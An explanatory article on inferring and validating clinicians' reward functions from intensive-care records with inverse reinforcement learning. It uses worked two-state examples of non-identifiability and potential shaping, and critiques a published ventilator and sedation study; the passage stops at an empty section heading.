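# Validating Rewards Inferred from Clinical Records Without Ground Truth

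## What an inferred clinician objective is, and why it cannot be checked directly

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers objectives from behaviour. An algorithm receives a record of what someone did in a long series of situations and searches for a reward, a numerical objective under which those choices would make sense. In medicine, the record is a hospital database, and the choices are those of one clinician or, more often, a great many. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications*, Chadi and Mousannif begin their list of clinical uses with work from 2013 on diabetes records. Work on ventilator weaning and sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, came later.

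Researchers want to infer clinicians' objectives partly because software that recommends treatment needs an objective. Someone has to express the goal as a number before ordinary reinforcement learning can start, and, as Chadi and Mousannif note, that number will depend on which clinician writes it. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez add in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* that an assistant with the right goal should cope better with unfamiliar patients than one with a list of rules, and that clinicians may be curious about what goals their own decisions reflect.

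Nobody wrote down the clinicians' objective at the time, so there is nothing to compare the algorithm's inferred objective with.

### Give the drug or wait

A patient with sepsis in an intensive care unit (ICU) still has low blood pressure after receiving fluids through a drip. The clinician can start a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, or wait an hour and look again. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* suggest fluids first and a vasopressor if the low pressure persists, and rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. The usual target is a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg, according to ICU Management & Practice (2026). The clinician must still judge how long it is reasonable to wait and how much exposure to the drug is worth accepting to raise the pressure by a few mmHg.

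Reinforcement learning describes this situation as a Markov decision process, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (Liu, Ngiam and Feng, 2019) explains its parts in clinical terms. The state *s* is the patient's condition at one moment, as far as measurements and background facts capture it. The action *a* is the treatment, here "give" or "wait". The transition model *P(s′|s,a)* estimates how likely each next state *s′* is after treatment *a* in state *s*. A policy specifies the treatment, or the probability of each treatment, for every state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the present state must include anything that matters from the patient's history.

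The reward *R(s,a)* assigns a number to a state and a treatment, and the decision-maker supposedly maximises its long-run sum. In an invented example, an hour at adequate pressure is worth 1, an hour at low pressure is worth 0, and each hour on the drug subtracts 0.2 because of the drug's risks. Pressure is adequate an hour later in 80% of cases with the drug and 40% without it. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step it lies in the future, is 0.9.

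If everything beyond the next hour's pressure is ignored, the arithmetic is short:

- Give: −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.52
- Wait: 0 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.36

These two figures are values of *Q(s,a)*, the total discounted reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following some policy afterwards. A real stay runs for days, and then the calculation has to refer to itself. For a decision-maker who acts as well as possible from the next step on, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, write it in a form equivalent to

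*Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]*

where E is the average over the next states that the transition model allows. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best thing one can do next.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from *R* and looks for the policy that picks the action with the highest *Q* in every state. With the numbers above, that policy is to give the drug. If the penalty for an hour on the drug rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the value of giving it drops to 0.22, below the 0.36 for waiting, so the best policy is to wait.

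### The same calculation, backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an unknown reward from known treatments. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A typical method proposes a reward, computes the resulting policy, compares that policy with the recorded treatments, adjusts the reward and repeats the process.

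"Optimal" is a lot to ask of people on a busy ward. If clinicians always chose the action with the highest *Q*, then a single recorded "wait" in the state above would rule out the reward with the 0.2 drug cost altogether. So many methods assume something looser, that the probability of a treatment is proportional to exp(α*Q(s,a)*):

*P(a|s) = exp(αQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s,b))*, with the sum over all available treatments *b*.

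This is the Boltzmann choice assumption, named after a distribution of the same form in physics. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, adopt it when they apply Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to patients on ventilators. The parameter α sets how closely choices track value. The clinician in the example gives the drug 50% of the time at α = 0, 69% at α = 5, and 96% at α = 20. For a given α, these probabilities depend only on the gap between the two values, here 0.16, so the assumption implies that clinicians make a mistake less often when it loses more value.

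Researchers can use these probabilities to score a reward against data. For example, clinicians might have given the drug in 70 of the 100 recorded hours when patients were in this state. With α still at 5, the predicted rate is 69% under a drug cost of 0.2 and 33% under a cost of 0.5. The likelihood of the records is the product of the probabilities of all 100 decisions, and it is more than a trillion times higher under the lower cost. A Bayesian method does this across the whole range of candidate rewards, combines the result with the researchers' prior beliefs, and returns a distribution over rewards. Yu and colleagues had no other information, so they started from a uniform prior.

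The trillion-to-one odds compare only two candidates, and they depend on the other assumptions in the calculation, including α, γ, the 80% and the 40%, and the idea that clinicians have those same percentages in mind. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a 2026 simulation study, lists the usual premises: the clinicians decided optimally or nearly so, and their behaviour encodes a coherent reward. Some premise of this kind is unavoidable. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) cites a "no free lunch" result that behaviour reveals nothing useful about its causes without some assumption about the decision-maker.

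A method is misspecified if it makes a wrong assumption about how clinicians turn goals and beliefs into decisions. It still returns a reward, but that reward does not describe any real clinician. Even with a correct assumption, several rewards may explain the data equally well, no matter how much data there is. This is called non-identifiability.

### What is in the records

Yu and colleagues drew their patients from MIMIC-III, a public database, as did Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 38,597 adults with 53,423 intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. An average admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements. The records include vital signs at roughly hourly intervals, intravenous drugs, medication orders, procedures,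 billing codes, free-text notes and dates of death. A larger successor, MIMIC-IV, now holds about 94,000 intensive care stays, according to *M3*, a paper on access to clinical data that takes the figure from the database's host.

Learning from such a database is "offline" (some papers say "batch"), meaning that the algorithm gets a fixed set of records and cannot try treatments to see what happens. This is a particular problem for inverse reinforcement learning because, as *Learning "What-if" Explanations* (2020) points out, its classic algorithms require either interaction with the environment or an exact model of how it behaves. A robot can turn left to find out what happens, but nobody may withhold a vasopressor from a patient in shock to improve a transition model. Riachi and colleagues describe testing policies on patients as infeasible or even unethical.

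Researchers must therefore estimate figures like the 80% and the 40% from the cases in which clinicians happened to treat or wait. If nearly everyone treats when pressure is very low, the records contain few waits, and those patients probably differed from the rest in some way that made the clinician wait. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, says the core problem of learning from acute-care records is that the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that the record only partly captures.

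Riachi and colleagues describe an algorithm trained on sepsis records that recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severely ill patients. Its reward penalised high organ-failure scores, and patients with high scores were the ones who needed, and received, aggressive treatment. The data included no severely ill patients who went without treatment, so the algorithm could not learn that they would have done worse. Its designers wrote the reward by hand. A method that infers the reward from similar records must also learn its transition model from them, and errors in that model can carry over into the reward.

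Yu and colleagues observe that medical records usually hold no explicit information about the true reward, and the contents of MIMIC-III fit that description. Its measurements describe the patient. Its drug entries describe the treatment, though not always accurately, since Zhao warns that a recorded action may be an order rather than a dose actually given. A date of death records an outcome, but not how the clinician weighed competing aims two days earlier. The notes come closest to recording an objective, since clinicians sometimes write down their reasons, but a sentence in a progress note doesn't specify how much weight the clinician gave to an hour of low blood pressure. Even *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), which looks for objectives in clinical text, treats reward functions as imperfect observations of what people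 want.

It is also unclear whose reward would be inferred, since the records combine the decisions of many clinicians who disagree. MIMIC's caregivers table has 7,567 entries. These include nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors, so the people who decided on vasopressors must have been far fewer, but there was certainly more than one. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method based on finding situations in which clinicians treat low blood pressure very differently. If half the doctors on a unit always give the drug in some state and the other half always wait, a method that fits one Boltzmann clinician to the pooled records infers from the 50% rate that giving and waiting are equally valuable, which every doctor on the unit would reject.

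Asking clinicians to state their objective does not settle what it is either, because people leave out goals that seem too obvious to mention, as Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez report.

### Three meanings of "validated"

When a paper claims to have validated an inferred reward, the claim may be about any of three things.

Behavioural fit is how well the policy derived from the reward reproduces the recorded treatments. Researchers can measure it from the records alone.

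Another is fidelity, meaning whether the inferred reward is what the clinicians were pursuing. A good fit to their behaviour does not establish this. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their method would perform close to the expert's level, as judged by the expert's own unknown reward, "even though we may never recover the expert's reward function". That guarantee is useful for building a machine that drives or flies as well as a person, because the reward is only a means of copying the behaviour. It is much less useful for learning what intensivists (intensive care doctors) care about, since the reward is then the finding itself.

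The remaining meaning is desirability, whether pursuing the inferred reward would be good for patients. Jarrett and colleagues borrow terms from economics for a closely related distinction, between descriptive analysis of what existing behaviour looks like and normative analysis of what ideal behaviour would be. A reward can have either fidelity or desirability without the other. If the unit is full and clinicians are, half-consciously, moving patients out early, a reward that puts a high value on short stays would be faithful. Acting on it would be bad for the patients because, as Zhao notes, rewarding short stays can mean rewarding premature discharge. Conversely, many people would endorse an inferred reward based only on survival as a goal, but it would poorly describe a doctor who was also trying to keep drug doses down.

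Researchers cannot check fidelity directly because the records do not contain the true reward. They also cannot check desirability directly when working offline, since they have no patients treated under the new objective. They can instead score a policy on historical data, but Zhao states that a high score is no evidence that the policy will improve care.

Published studies therefore rely on several indirect checks. Researchers set aside part of the records and report action matching, the share of these held-out decisions in which the model chooses the same treatment as the clinician. They may run the same test on behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict treatments directly from patient data, without a reward. They also simulate patients, generate decisions from a reward they chose, and measure how well the method recovers it. Other checks include showing the inferred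 reward to clinicians and asking whether it makes sense, comparing it with treatment guidelines and with other clinicians' decisions for similar patients, and testing whether patients did better when their care scored well under it.

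## A worked example: two objectives that predict the same treatments

Some rewards differ sharply but predict exactly the same treatments, so no check based on recorded treatments can distinguish them. A ward with two patient states and two treatments shows how this happens and is small enough to work out by hand.

A patient's blood pressure is either low (L) or normal (N), and every hour the clinician gives a vasopressor or waits. These invented figures are the chance of normal pressure an hour later:

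| Pressure now | Drug | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Normal | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The true reward is 1 if the next state is normal and 0 if it is low, minus 0.2 whenever the clinician gives the drug. The discount factor is 0.9. This example continues indefinitely instead of stopping after one hour like the earlier one, so the value of normal pressure also includes the later rewards it makes more likely.

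On average, an hour on the drug in L earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and an hour of waiting earns 0.3. In N the figures are 0.75 for the drug and 0.9 for waiting. Suppose the clinician treats in L and waits in N, and write *V(s)* for the long-run value of starting in state *s* under that policy:

- *V(L)* = 0.6 + 0.9 × [0.8 *V(N)* + 0.2 *V(L)*]
- *V(N)* = 0.9 + 0.9 × [0.9 *V(N)* + 0.1 *V(L)*]

The solution is *V(L)* = 8.37 and *V(N)* = 8.70. We can check whether any policy does better by changing one decision and then returning to the original policy. Waiting once in L lowers the value from 8.37 to 7.93, and giving the drug once in N lowers it from 8.70 to 8.57. Neither change helps, so the policy is optimal. Boltzmann clinicians with α = 5 would follow it less consistently, giving the drug in 90% of low-pressure hours and 34% of normal ones.

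### A reward that seems to favour deterioration

Now take the true reward and add 0.9Φ(next state) − Φ(present state), where Φ assigns some number to each state. This operation is potential shaping, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The 0.9 is the discount factor. With Φ(L) = 2 and Φ(N) = 0, the rewards before the drug cost are:

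| What happens in the hour | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to normal (recovery) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Low to low | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Normal to normal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Normal to low (deterioration) | 0 | +1.8 | +1.8 |

An intensivist shown the last column would presumably throw it out. It penalises recovery, and nothing earns as much as a patient getting worse.

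The shaped reward still leads to the same treatments, because later penalties cancel every bonus. If a patient deteriorates in one hour and recovers in the next, the true reward for those two hours is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the shaped reward is 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9. If the patient never recovers, the penalty of 0.2 an hour, discounted and added up forever, comes to 1.8 and cancels the bonus. In general, Φ for each state after the first enters the discounted sum twice with opposite signs, so only −Φ for the starting state remains.

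Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping lowers the *Q*-value of every action in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*). In the example, both *Q*-values in L fall by 2 and those in N do not change.

| | *Q*, true reward | *Q*, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low, drug | 8.37 | 6.37 |
| Low, wait | 7.93 | 5.93 |
| Normal, drug | 8.57 | 8.57 |
| Normal, wait | 8.70 | 8.70 |

Both rewards give the same best action in each state and the same gap between the two action values, so the Boltzmann choice probabilities are also the same. Each recorded decision is therefore equally probable under both rewards. In the earlier comparison, a hundred decisions favoured one drug cost over another by more than a trillion to one. Here the odds stay exactly even however many decisions there are, whether researchers fitted the model to them or held them out. Action matching is identical too. Any other pair of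 numbers for Φ would have worked as well, so there are infinitely many such rewards. The non-identifiability is exact in this example, but approximate in real ventilator records, where quite different weights fit almost equally well.

The shaped reward is arguably the same objective as the true reward, because both rank any two complete courses of illness from the same starting state identically. But a claim that an inferred reward is faithful can then be right about the ranking and still wrong about the individual entries, which are what people read. Anyone who reported, based on the entries, that these clinicians dislike recovery would be wrong, and nobody could detect the error from the records.

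### When the drug works less well

Many methods return a reward that depends only on the state and the treatment, with no mention of what happens next. To put the shaped reward in that form, average it over the next states. For the drug in L, that is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−0.2) − 0.2 = −1.04. The full table is:

| State | Drug | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −1.04 | −0.44 |
| Normal | 0.84 | 1.08 |

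On the original ward, this table gives the same *Q* values as before. But Skalse and Abate (2024) warn in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward and its averaged version are equivalent only under one particular transition function.

Suppose someone uses the table at a hospital where the drug restores normal pressure in only 45% of low-pressure hours instead of 80%, with everything else unchanged. Under the true reward, giving the drug in L is now worth 6.92 and waiting 6.83, so the clinician should still treat. Under the table, the drug is worth 4.37 and waiting 4.52, so the best policy is to wait. Following that policy lowers the true expected total for a patient who starts with low pressure by 0.40, or about 6%. Treating is best under the true reward if the drug works more than about 39% of the time, but under the table it has to work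 about 50% of the time.

The trouble comes from the averaging, because the entry of −1.04 was computed with the old 80%, and at 45% the right average would be −0.76. If the method had kept the shaping term in its next-state form, with −1 for recovery and −0.2 for staying low, the values in L would be 4.92 for the drug and 4.83 for waiting. Those are the true values minus 2, so the best policy is still to treat.

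Even the true reward fails this way if someone averages it first. The resulting table has 0.6 for the drug in L and 0.3 for waiting. If the drug worked no better than waiting, the table would still favour the drug by 0.3, whereas the true reward would favour waiting by 0.2.

Even if the reward keeps its next-state form, the shaping term cancels only if its discount factor matches the one used for planning. Someone who plans on the original ward with a discount factor of 0.5 should treat in L under the true reward but wait under the shaped one, whether or not the shaped reward is averaged.

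### Beliefs that look like goals

So far, the method has used a correct model of how clinicians decide. An incorrect model creates a separate problem, and in the simplest case the model is wrong about what clinicians believe.

A clinician withholds a drug whose benefit is worth 0.8 on some scale because it sometimes causes a serious bleed. The expected harm is the weight the clinician puts on a bleed multiplied by the risk they believe the drug carries. A weight of 10 and a believed risk of 10% give an expected harm of 1, as do a weight of 50 and a believed risk of 2%. In both cases, the expected harm exceeds the benefit by 0.2, so the clinician withholds the drug with the same probability.

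The records show that the clinician withheld the drug, but not what bleeding risk the clinician had in mind, so an inverse reinforcement learning method normally estimates that risk from patient outcomes. If the estimate is 2%, the method returns a weight of 50 on bleeding. If the clinician actually believed the risk was 10%, the correct weight was 10. The method has then misread a mistaken belief about risk as a stronger aversion to bleeding, and overstated that aversion by a factor of five.

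The two clinicians would react differently to a good trial that put the risk at 2%. The clinician with the weight of 10 would now expect a harm of 0.2 and start prescribing, while the clinician with the weight of 50 already assumed that risk and would change nothing. A hospital that wanted to change prescribing would need to inform the first about the risk and argue with the second about how bad a bleed is. Software that adopted the weight of 50 would also withhold a similar drug with a known 5% risk, because it would count the harm as 2.5, whereas the first clinician would count it as 0.5 and prescribe the drug.

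More records of the same decision do not help tell the two objectives apart. Asking clinicians at the time what risk they expected would help, as would finding cases in which they clearly knew the risk was different.

### What demonstrations can and cannot separate

Skalse and colleagues work out which rewards are indistinguishable in an idealised setting with finitely many states, unlimited data, and decision-makers who follow the assumed rule exactly. For Boltzmann decision-makers with a known α, two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if one can be turned into the other by potential shaping and a second operation they call S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states while keeping its average the same.

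Redistribution can look even stranger than shaping. After the drug in L, the true reward gives 1 for recovery and 0 for staying low, which averages 0.8 before the drug cost. A reward that gives 0 for recovery and 4 for staying low also averages 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so no set of decisions from the original ward could distinguish the two. In the hospital where the drug works 45% of the time, the second reward averages 2.2, nearly triple its original value, even though the drug is less effective there.

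If a method allows only rewards that depend on state and treatment, redistribution is no longer possible and only the averaged form of shaping remains. The table containing −1.04 is an example of that form, so the restriction does not solve the ward's problem.

Demonstrations can separate everything else. On the two-state ward with α = 5, and with the rest of the reward fixed, clinicians who assigned the drug a penalty of 0.5 instead of 0.2 would give it at a different rate, and enough records would reveal the difference. This works only because Boltzmann clinicians make mistakes at a rate that depends on the drug penalty. Perfectly optimal clinicians would always treat in L and always wait in N, and any drug penalty from about 0.06 to 1.09 would produce that pattern. Skalse and colleagues prove that optimal behaviour leaves this wider ambiguity in general. The size of the drug penalty therefore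 has to be inferred from the error rate, and the inference is only as good as the assumption about how errors arise.

That assumption is hard to test on the same data. Skalse and Abate point out that if a policy gives every action a positive probability, its choice probabilities always match the Boltzmann formula for some *Q*, and every *Q* corresponds to some reward. A sufficiently flexible method could therefore fit a clinician who chose treatments by tossing a biased coin. A good fit shows that the method can describe the clinician's behaviour, but not whether the clinician was maximising anything.

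Skalse and Abate also work out which wrong assumptions each method can survive. The answer depends on what the user wants from the reward:

- To find the best policy, a method that assumes Boltzmann choice needs only that clinicians choose the best action more often than any other in every state, and never rule an action out completely.
- To rank all policies correctly, the same method can survive a wrong α and no other error in the choice rule.
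- A method that assumes perfect optimality cannot survive any departure from it, for either purpose.

The clinician who overestimates the bleeding risk does not meet the requirement for finding the best policy. With a weight of 10 and a real risk of 2%, the best action is to prescribe, but this clinician usually withholds the drug. The requirement may still hold in much routine care.

Their results are stricter about the environment, because all the standard methods lose their guarantee if the transition model or the discount factor is even slightly wrong. The error in the inferred reward can reach 0.5, on a distance scale from 0 to 1, even when the assumed transitions are arbitrarily close to the real ones. A transition model estimated from hospital records is always a little wrong, so in theory no clinical study has the guarantee.

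These are worst cases, and they do not show that a small error in the transition model usually ruins the reward. Skalse and colleagues note that their strongest result about new environments requires rewards that can depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate similarly qualify another theorem, about small errors in the observed behaviour. The problem in their proof arises only for rewards that are close to zero everywhere, which they consider unlikely. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021, in which wrong behaviour models caused large errors in the reward but better models reduced them. Those experiments are more encouraging than the theorems, but researchers still have to find out how wrong their model of clinicians is.

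### When the candidates agree on what to do

Skalse and colleagues answer much of this by pointing out that recovering the one true reward is often unnecessary. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision in the intended use, it doesn't matter which one the method returns. On the original ward, the true reward and the shaped one both lead to treating in L and waiting in N. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for Boltzmann behaviour. If the behaviour model is right and the environment is unchanged, every candidate reward ranks all policies in the same order.

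The strength of the reply depends on what the reward is for. It is strong if the reward will be used in software that copies current practice on similar patients. It is weaker for a new hospital or a new drug, where the candidate rewards can predict different treatments. If the aim is to learn what clinicians value, the reward itself is what will be used, and at most its ranking of policies can be trusted.

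In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) criticize the "same decision" test because it is hard to verify outside simple cases and because one disagreeing candidate is enough to fail it, even if acting on the wrong reward would make the results almost no worse. They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the candidates and treat it as the true one, without estimating how much worse the results might be.

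Their alternative is to choose the option whose worst loss over all the candidates is smallest. Take the hospital where the drug works 45% of the time, and suppose the only candidates are the true reward and the shaped table. For a patient who starts with low pressure, the losses compared with the best policy under each candidate are:

| Policy in L | Loss if the true reward is right | Loss if the shaped table is right |
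|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | 0.49 |
| Wait | 0.40 | 0 |

If the hospital must adopt one rule for everybody, the robust choice is to wait, because waiting has a worst-case loss of 0.40, compared with 0.49 for treating. Waiting happens to be the wrong choice here, since the method limits the worst-case loss but doesn't claim to find the right reward. Treating patients at random would reduce the worst-case loss to about 0.22, but an ethics committee probably wouldn't approve it. Lazzati and Metelli call the lowest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for that use. High uninformativeness is a reason to collect other evidence before acting.

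The problem is harder than two candidates suggest, because the full set contains a table for every choice of Φ, and the worst loss grows with Φ. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by requiring every reward to lie between 0 and 1. Some such limit is necessary, and in clinical use someone would have to justify it.

For anyone who wants to publish a single reward, the robust choice under their approach is a kind of centre of the candidate set. They show that this centre need not belong to the set, so the safest reward to report may not explain the recorded decisions.

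### What a confidence interval covers

Everything above would be true even with unlimited data. Real studies have a limited number of patients, and flexible inverse reinforcement learning methods have generally lacked confidence intervals. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026; first posted in December 2025) shows how to construct them for some of the quantities people want.

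Van der Laan and colleagues assume a model closely related to Boltzmann choice, in which the decision-maker also gets a bonus for keeping choices unpredictable. Under that assumption, the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities is always one reward that fits the data. If clinicians give the drug in 90% of low-pressure hours, then rewards of log 0.9, or −0.11, for the drug and log 0.1, or −2.30, for waiting will reproduce their behaviour in that state. This reward contains only what behaviour cloning would have found. But it differs from the true reward only by averaged shaping, which changes the value of every policy by the same amount. The difference in value between two policies is therefore correct, and van der Laan and colleagues can put an interval around it without deciding which reward is the true one. This holds only if the policies are evaluated with the decision-maker's own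 discount factor and the original transitions.

An interval for the reward itself requires a normalisation, which is a convention for picking one candidate from the set. A common choice is to fix the reward of some reference action at zero in every state. On the two-state ward, setting the reward for waiting to zero turns the true reward into 0.89 for the drug in L and −0.09 for the drug in N. These values no longer show the 0.2 penalty for giving the drug or the value of normal blood pressure. With enough patients, the interval around 0.89 could be made arbitrarily narrow, but it would still mislead a reader who took it for the clinicians' opinion of the drug. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest using domain knowledge to choose the convention, for instance when an outside option plausibly has no immediate reward, but leaving a patient's blood pressure low is not obviously such an option.

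The intervals also assume that the choice rule is correct, that the researcher knows the discount factor, and that every action has at least some minimum probability in every state. The last assumption is doubtful in intensive care, where almost nobody withholds treatment at the lowest pressures.

In simulations with 2,500 to 10,000 trajectories, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 90% and 97% of the time. Van der Laan and colleagues then applied the method to 731 episodes of acute illness from a 1987 American survey. On each day of illness, an employed person chose whether to work and whether to see a doctor. They estimated what would happen if nobody could see a doctor in the first three days of an illness.

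Under the inferred reward, people were *better* off without the visits, by 0.38 (interval 0.31 to 0.46). This is probably weak evidence about whether seeing a doctor helps. The model gives visits a low reward because they were uncommon, and it treats a person's unrecorded reasons for going on a particular day as random noise, which the value calculation leaves out.

That estimate rose only from 0.38 to 0.41 when the researchers raised the assumed discount factor from 0.90 to 0.99. The normalised rewards changed much more. With the reward for working without seeing a doctor fixed at zero, the reward for staying home without a visit at the start of an illness rose from 0.18 (interval −0.08 to 0.43) to 0.86 (interval 0.35 to 1.37). Each interval accounts for sampling error under one assumed discount factor, and recorded choices alone do not determine which factor is right.

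## Ventilator weaning and sedation: predicting held-out decisions

Patients on ventilators are usually sedated, and clinicians have to judge how deep the sedation should be and when a patient can breathe unaided. Removing the breathing tube too early makes complications more likely and may mean the tube has to be reinserted (reintubation), while waiting too long makes the stay cost more. Yu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how clinicians weigh these considerations, and checked the result mainly by action matching.

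The study started with 8,860 MIMIC-III admissions of adults on invasive ventilation (through a tube in the windpipe). It excluded patients who spent less than 24 hours on the ventilator or died before discharge, then kept the 707 admissions in which the sedative was propofol. The training set has 566 of these and the test set has 141.

Heart rate appears in the records several times an hour, but arterial pH (the acidity of the blood) only every few hours. Yu and colleagues fitted a curve to each measurement and read off a value every ten minutes, so much of the data is interpolated. The state has 13 features, including age, weight, heart rate, breathing rate, several ventilator readings and whether the patient is currently on the ventilator, but it does not include the current propofol dose. An action combines a ventilator setting (on or off) with one of four propofol levels, so there are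 eight possible actions.

### Seven weights and how the search works

The form of the reward came from earlier work by Prasad and colleagues and from extubation guidelines at a Pennsylvania hospital. Only its seven weights were unknown. They lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so equal weights would be about 0.14 each.

| Weight | What it multiplies | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Bonus for heart rate, breathing rate and arterial pH within their normal ranges | 0.26 |
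| C2 | Penalty for a jump of more than 20% in one of these between steps | 0.06 |
| C3 | Bonus at the moment the patient comes off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| C4 | Bonus for each further step off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| C5 | Penalty, while off the ventilator, for each of three oxygenation criteria the patient fails | 0.08 |
| C6 | Each further step on the ventilator, which the text describes as a cost | 0.28 |
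| C7 | Penalty for going from off the ventilator to on | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues first tried Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, which looks for a reward whose policy produces the same average features as the experts' decisions. The algorithm never converged. They attributed this to features tied to length of stay and number of intubations, which depend on things like bed shortages and personal habit and so don't separate good decisions from bad ones.

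Yu and colleagues then used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which walks over a grid of weight vectors. At each step, the algorithm picks a neighbouring vector, computes the best policy under it, and calculates the Boltzmann likelihood of the recorded decisions. With a uniform prior, it always accepts a vector that makes the decisions more probable, and accepts a worse one with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the current one. Riachi and colleagues describe this rule in their review of the study. Over many steps, the walk should visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability, which would show the range of weights consistent with the data. Yu and colleagues report only the vector where the walk settled, without that range.

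Without a simulator to plan in, researchers can only approximate the best policy. Yu and colleagues used fitted Q-iteration, which starts with a guess at the *Q* values. Each round adds the reward of each recorded step to the discounted best value of the next state, then fits a regression model to the results. The values stopped changing after about 40 rounds. Riachi and colleagues warn that such estimates can be badly wrong for treatments that clinicians rarely gave, and suggest rejecting any weight vector whose policy depends on those treatments.

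### The match rates

Yu and colleagues compared the policy from the inferred weights with policies from equal weights and from three weight vectors drawn at random. These are the percentages of held-out decisions that each policy matched:

| Weights | Both actions | Ventilator | Propofol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 53.9 | 99.7 | 54.2 |
| Equal | 53.5 | 99.6 | 53.9 |
| Random 1 | 23.5 | 45.7 | 51.0 |
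| Random 2 | 14.1 | 35.5 | 39.1 |
| Random 3 | 17.2 | 34.9 | 54.1 |

The inferred weights beat equal weights by 0.4 percentage points, or about 600 of the 150,100 test steps. An average test admission has 1,065 steps, so part of one patient's stay could account for the whole difference.

Yu and colleagues conclude from the inferred weights that doctors prioritize keeping vital signs in range and limiting time on the ventilator. But the held-out decisions provide almost no evidence for these weights over equal weights on all seven terms. Riachi and colleagues make the same criticism and suggest that the terms may overlap. A failed extubation disturbs the vital signs and leads to more hours on the ventilator, so a method can shift weight among C1, C6 and C7 without changing the policy much.

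Equal weights also do not mean equal priorities, because the terms have different scales. C1 contributes to the reward at every step, whereas C7 applies only when a patient goes onto the ventilator. Under equal weights, a heart rate far outside its range for three hours is penalized about 18 times as heavily as a reintubation.

Yu and colleagues also claim that clinicians attend more to heart rate and breathing rate than to oxygenation. They base this on feature importance, which measures how much the fitted *Q* function relies on each patient feature. The top three features under the inferred weights were age, heart rate and breathing rate, and the pattern was very similar under the equal weights. The equal weights don't come from clinicians' decisions, so a ranking that they also produce is poor evidence of what clinicians want. Heart rate and breathing rate probably rank high because the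 researchers put them in the reward. Age isn't in the reward, and presumably comes first because it helps predict how a patient will do.

### Three odd results

Yu and colleagues list reintubation among the main factors in these decisions, yet its inferred weight is 0.02. If C6 is a penalty, the direct penalty for a reintubation is the same as for 43 seconds on the ventilator. The overlap that Riachi and colleagues describe could partly explain the low weight, since the consequences of a reintubation also count under other terms. The formula may also contribute, because it penalises any move from off the ventilator to on it, including a first intubation that the patient needed.

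The sign of C6 is a more basic problem. The text calls this term the cost of each additional hour on the ventilator, but the printed formula adds it to the reward. This may be only a misprint, but if the software used the printed sign, C6's weight, the largest of the seven, would mean that clinicians like to keep patients on the ventilator, the opposite of the published reading. Fitting the weights to the data could not have corrected a wrong sign, because no weight could be negative.

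Neither sign for C6 obviously fits the 99.7% match. Counting only terms C4 to C6, a step off the ventilator scores 0.16 to 0.40 higher than a step on it if C6 is a penalty, and lower by the same amount if C6 is a bonus. Unless the vital-sign terms cancel this difference, the policy should keep nearly everyone off the ventilator or nearly everyone on it.

The last oddity is that the inferred weights matched sedation decisions least often in "expert" cases, where a reward that captured expert goals ought to do best. Yu and colleagues called a case "expert" if clinicians intubated the patient once and the trial of unaided breathing succeeded. The weights matched 44.5% of propofol decisions in these cases, 48.5% when there was one intubation but the breathing trial failed, and 63.4% when there was more than one intubation.

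They attribute this to experts' rewards being harder to infer. But the equal weights, which involve no inference, show the same pattern (44.4%, 48.4% and 62.8%), so the cause must lie in the patients or their doses. Perhaps patients with several intubations spend longer at one steady dose. The label "expert" also describes how the case turned out, and a skilled clinician can have a patient who fails a breathing trial.

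### Copying the last setting

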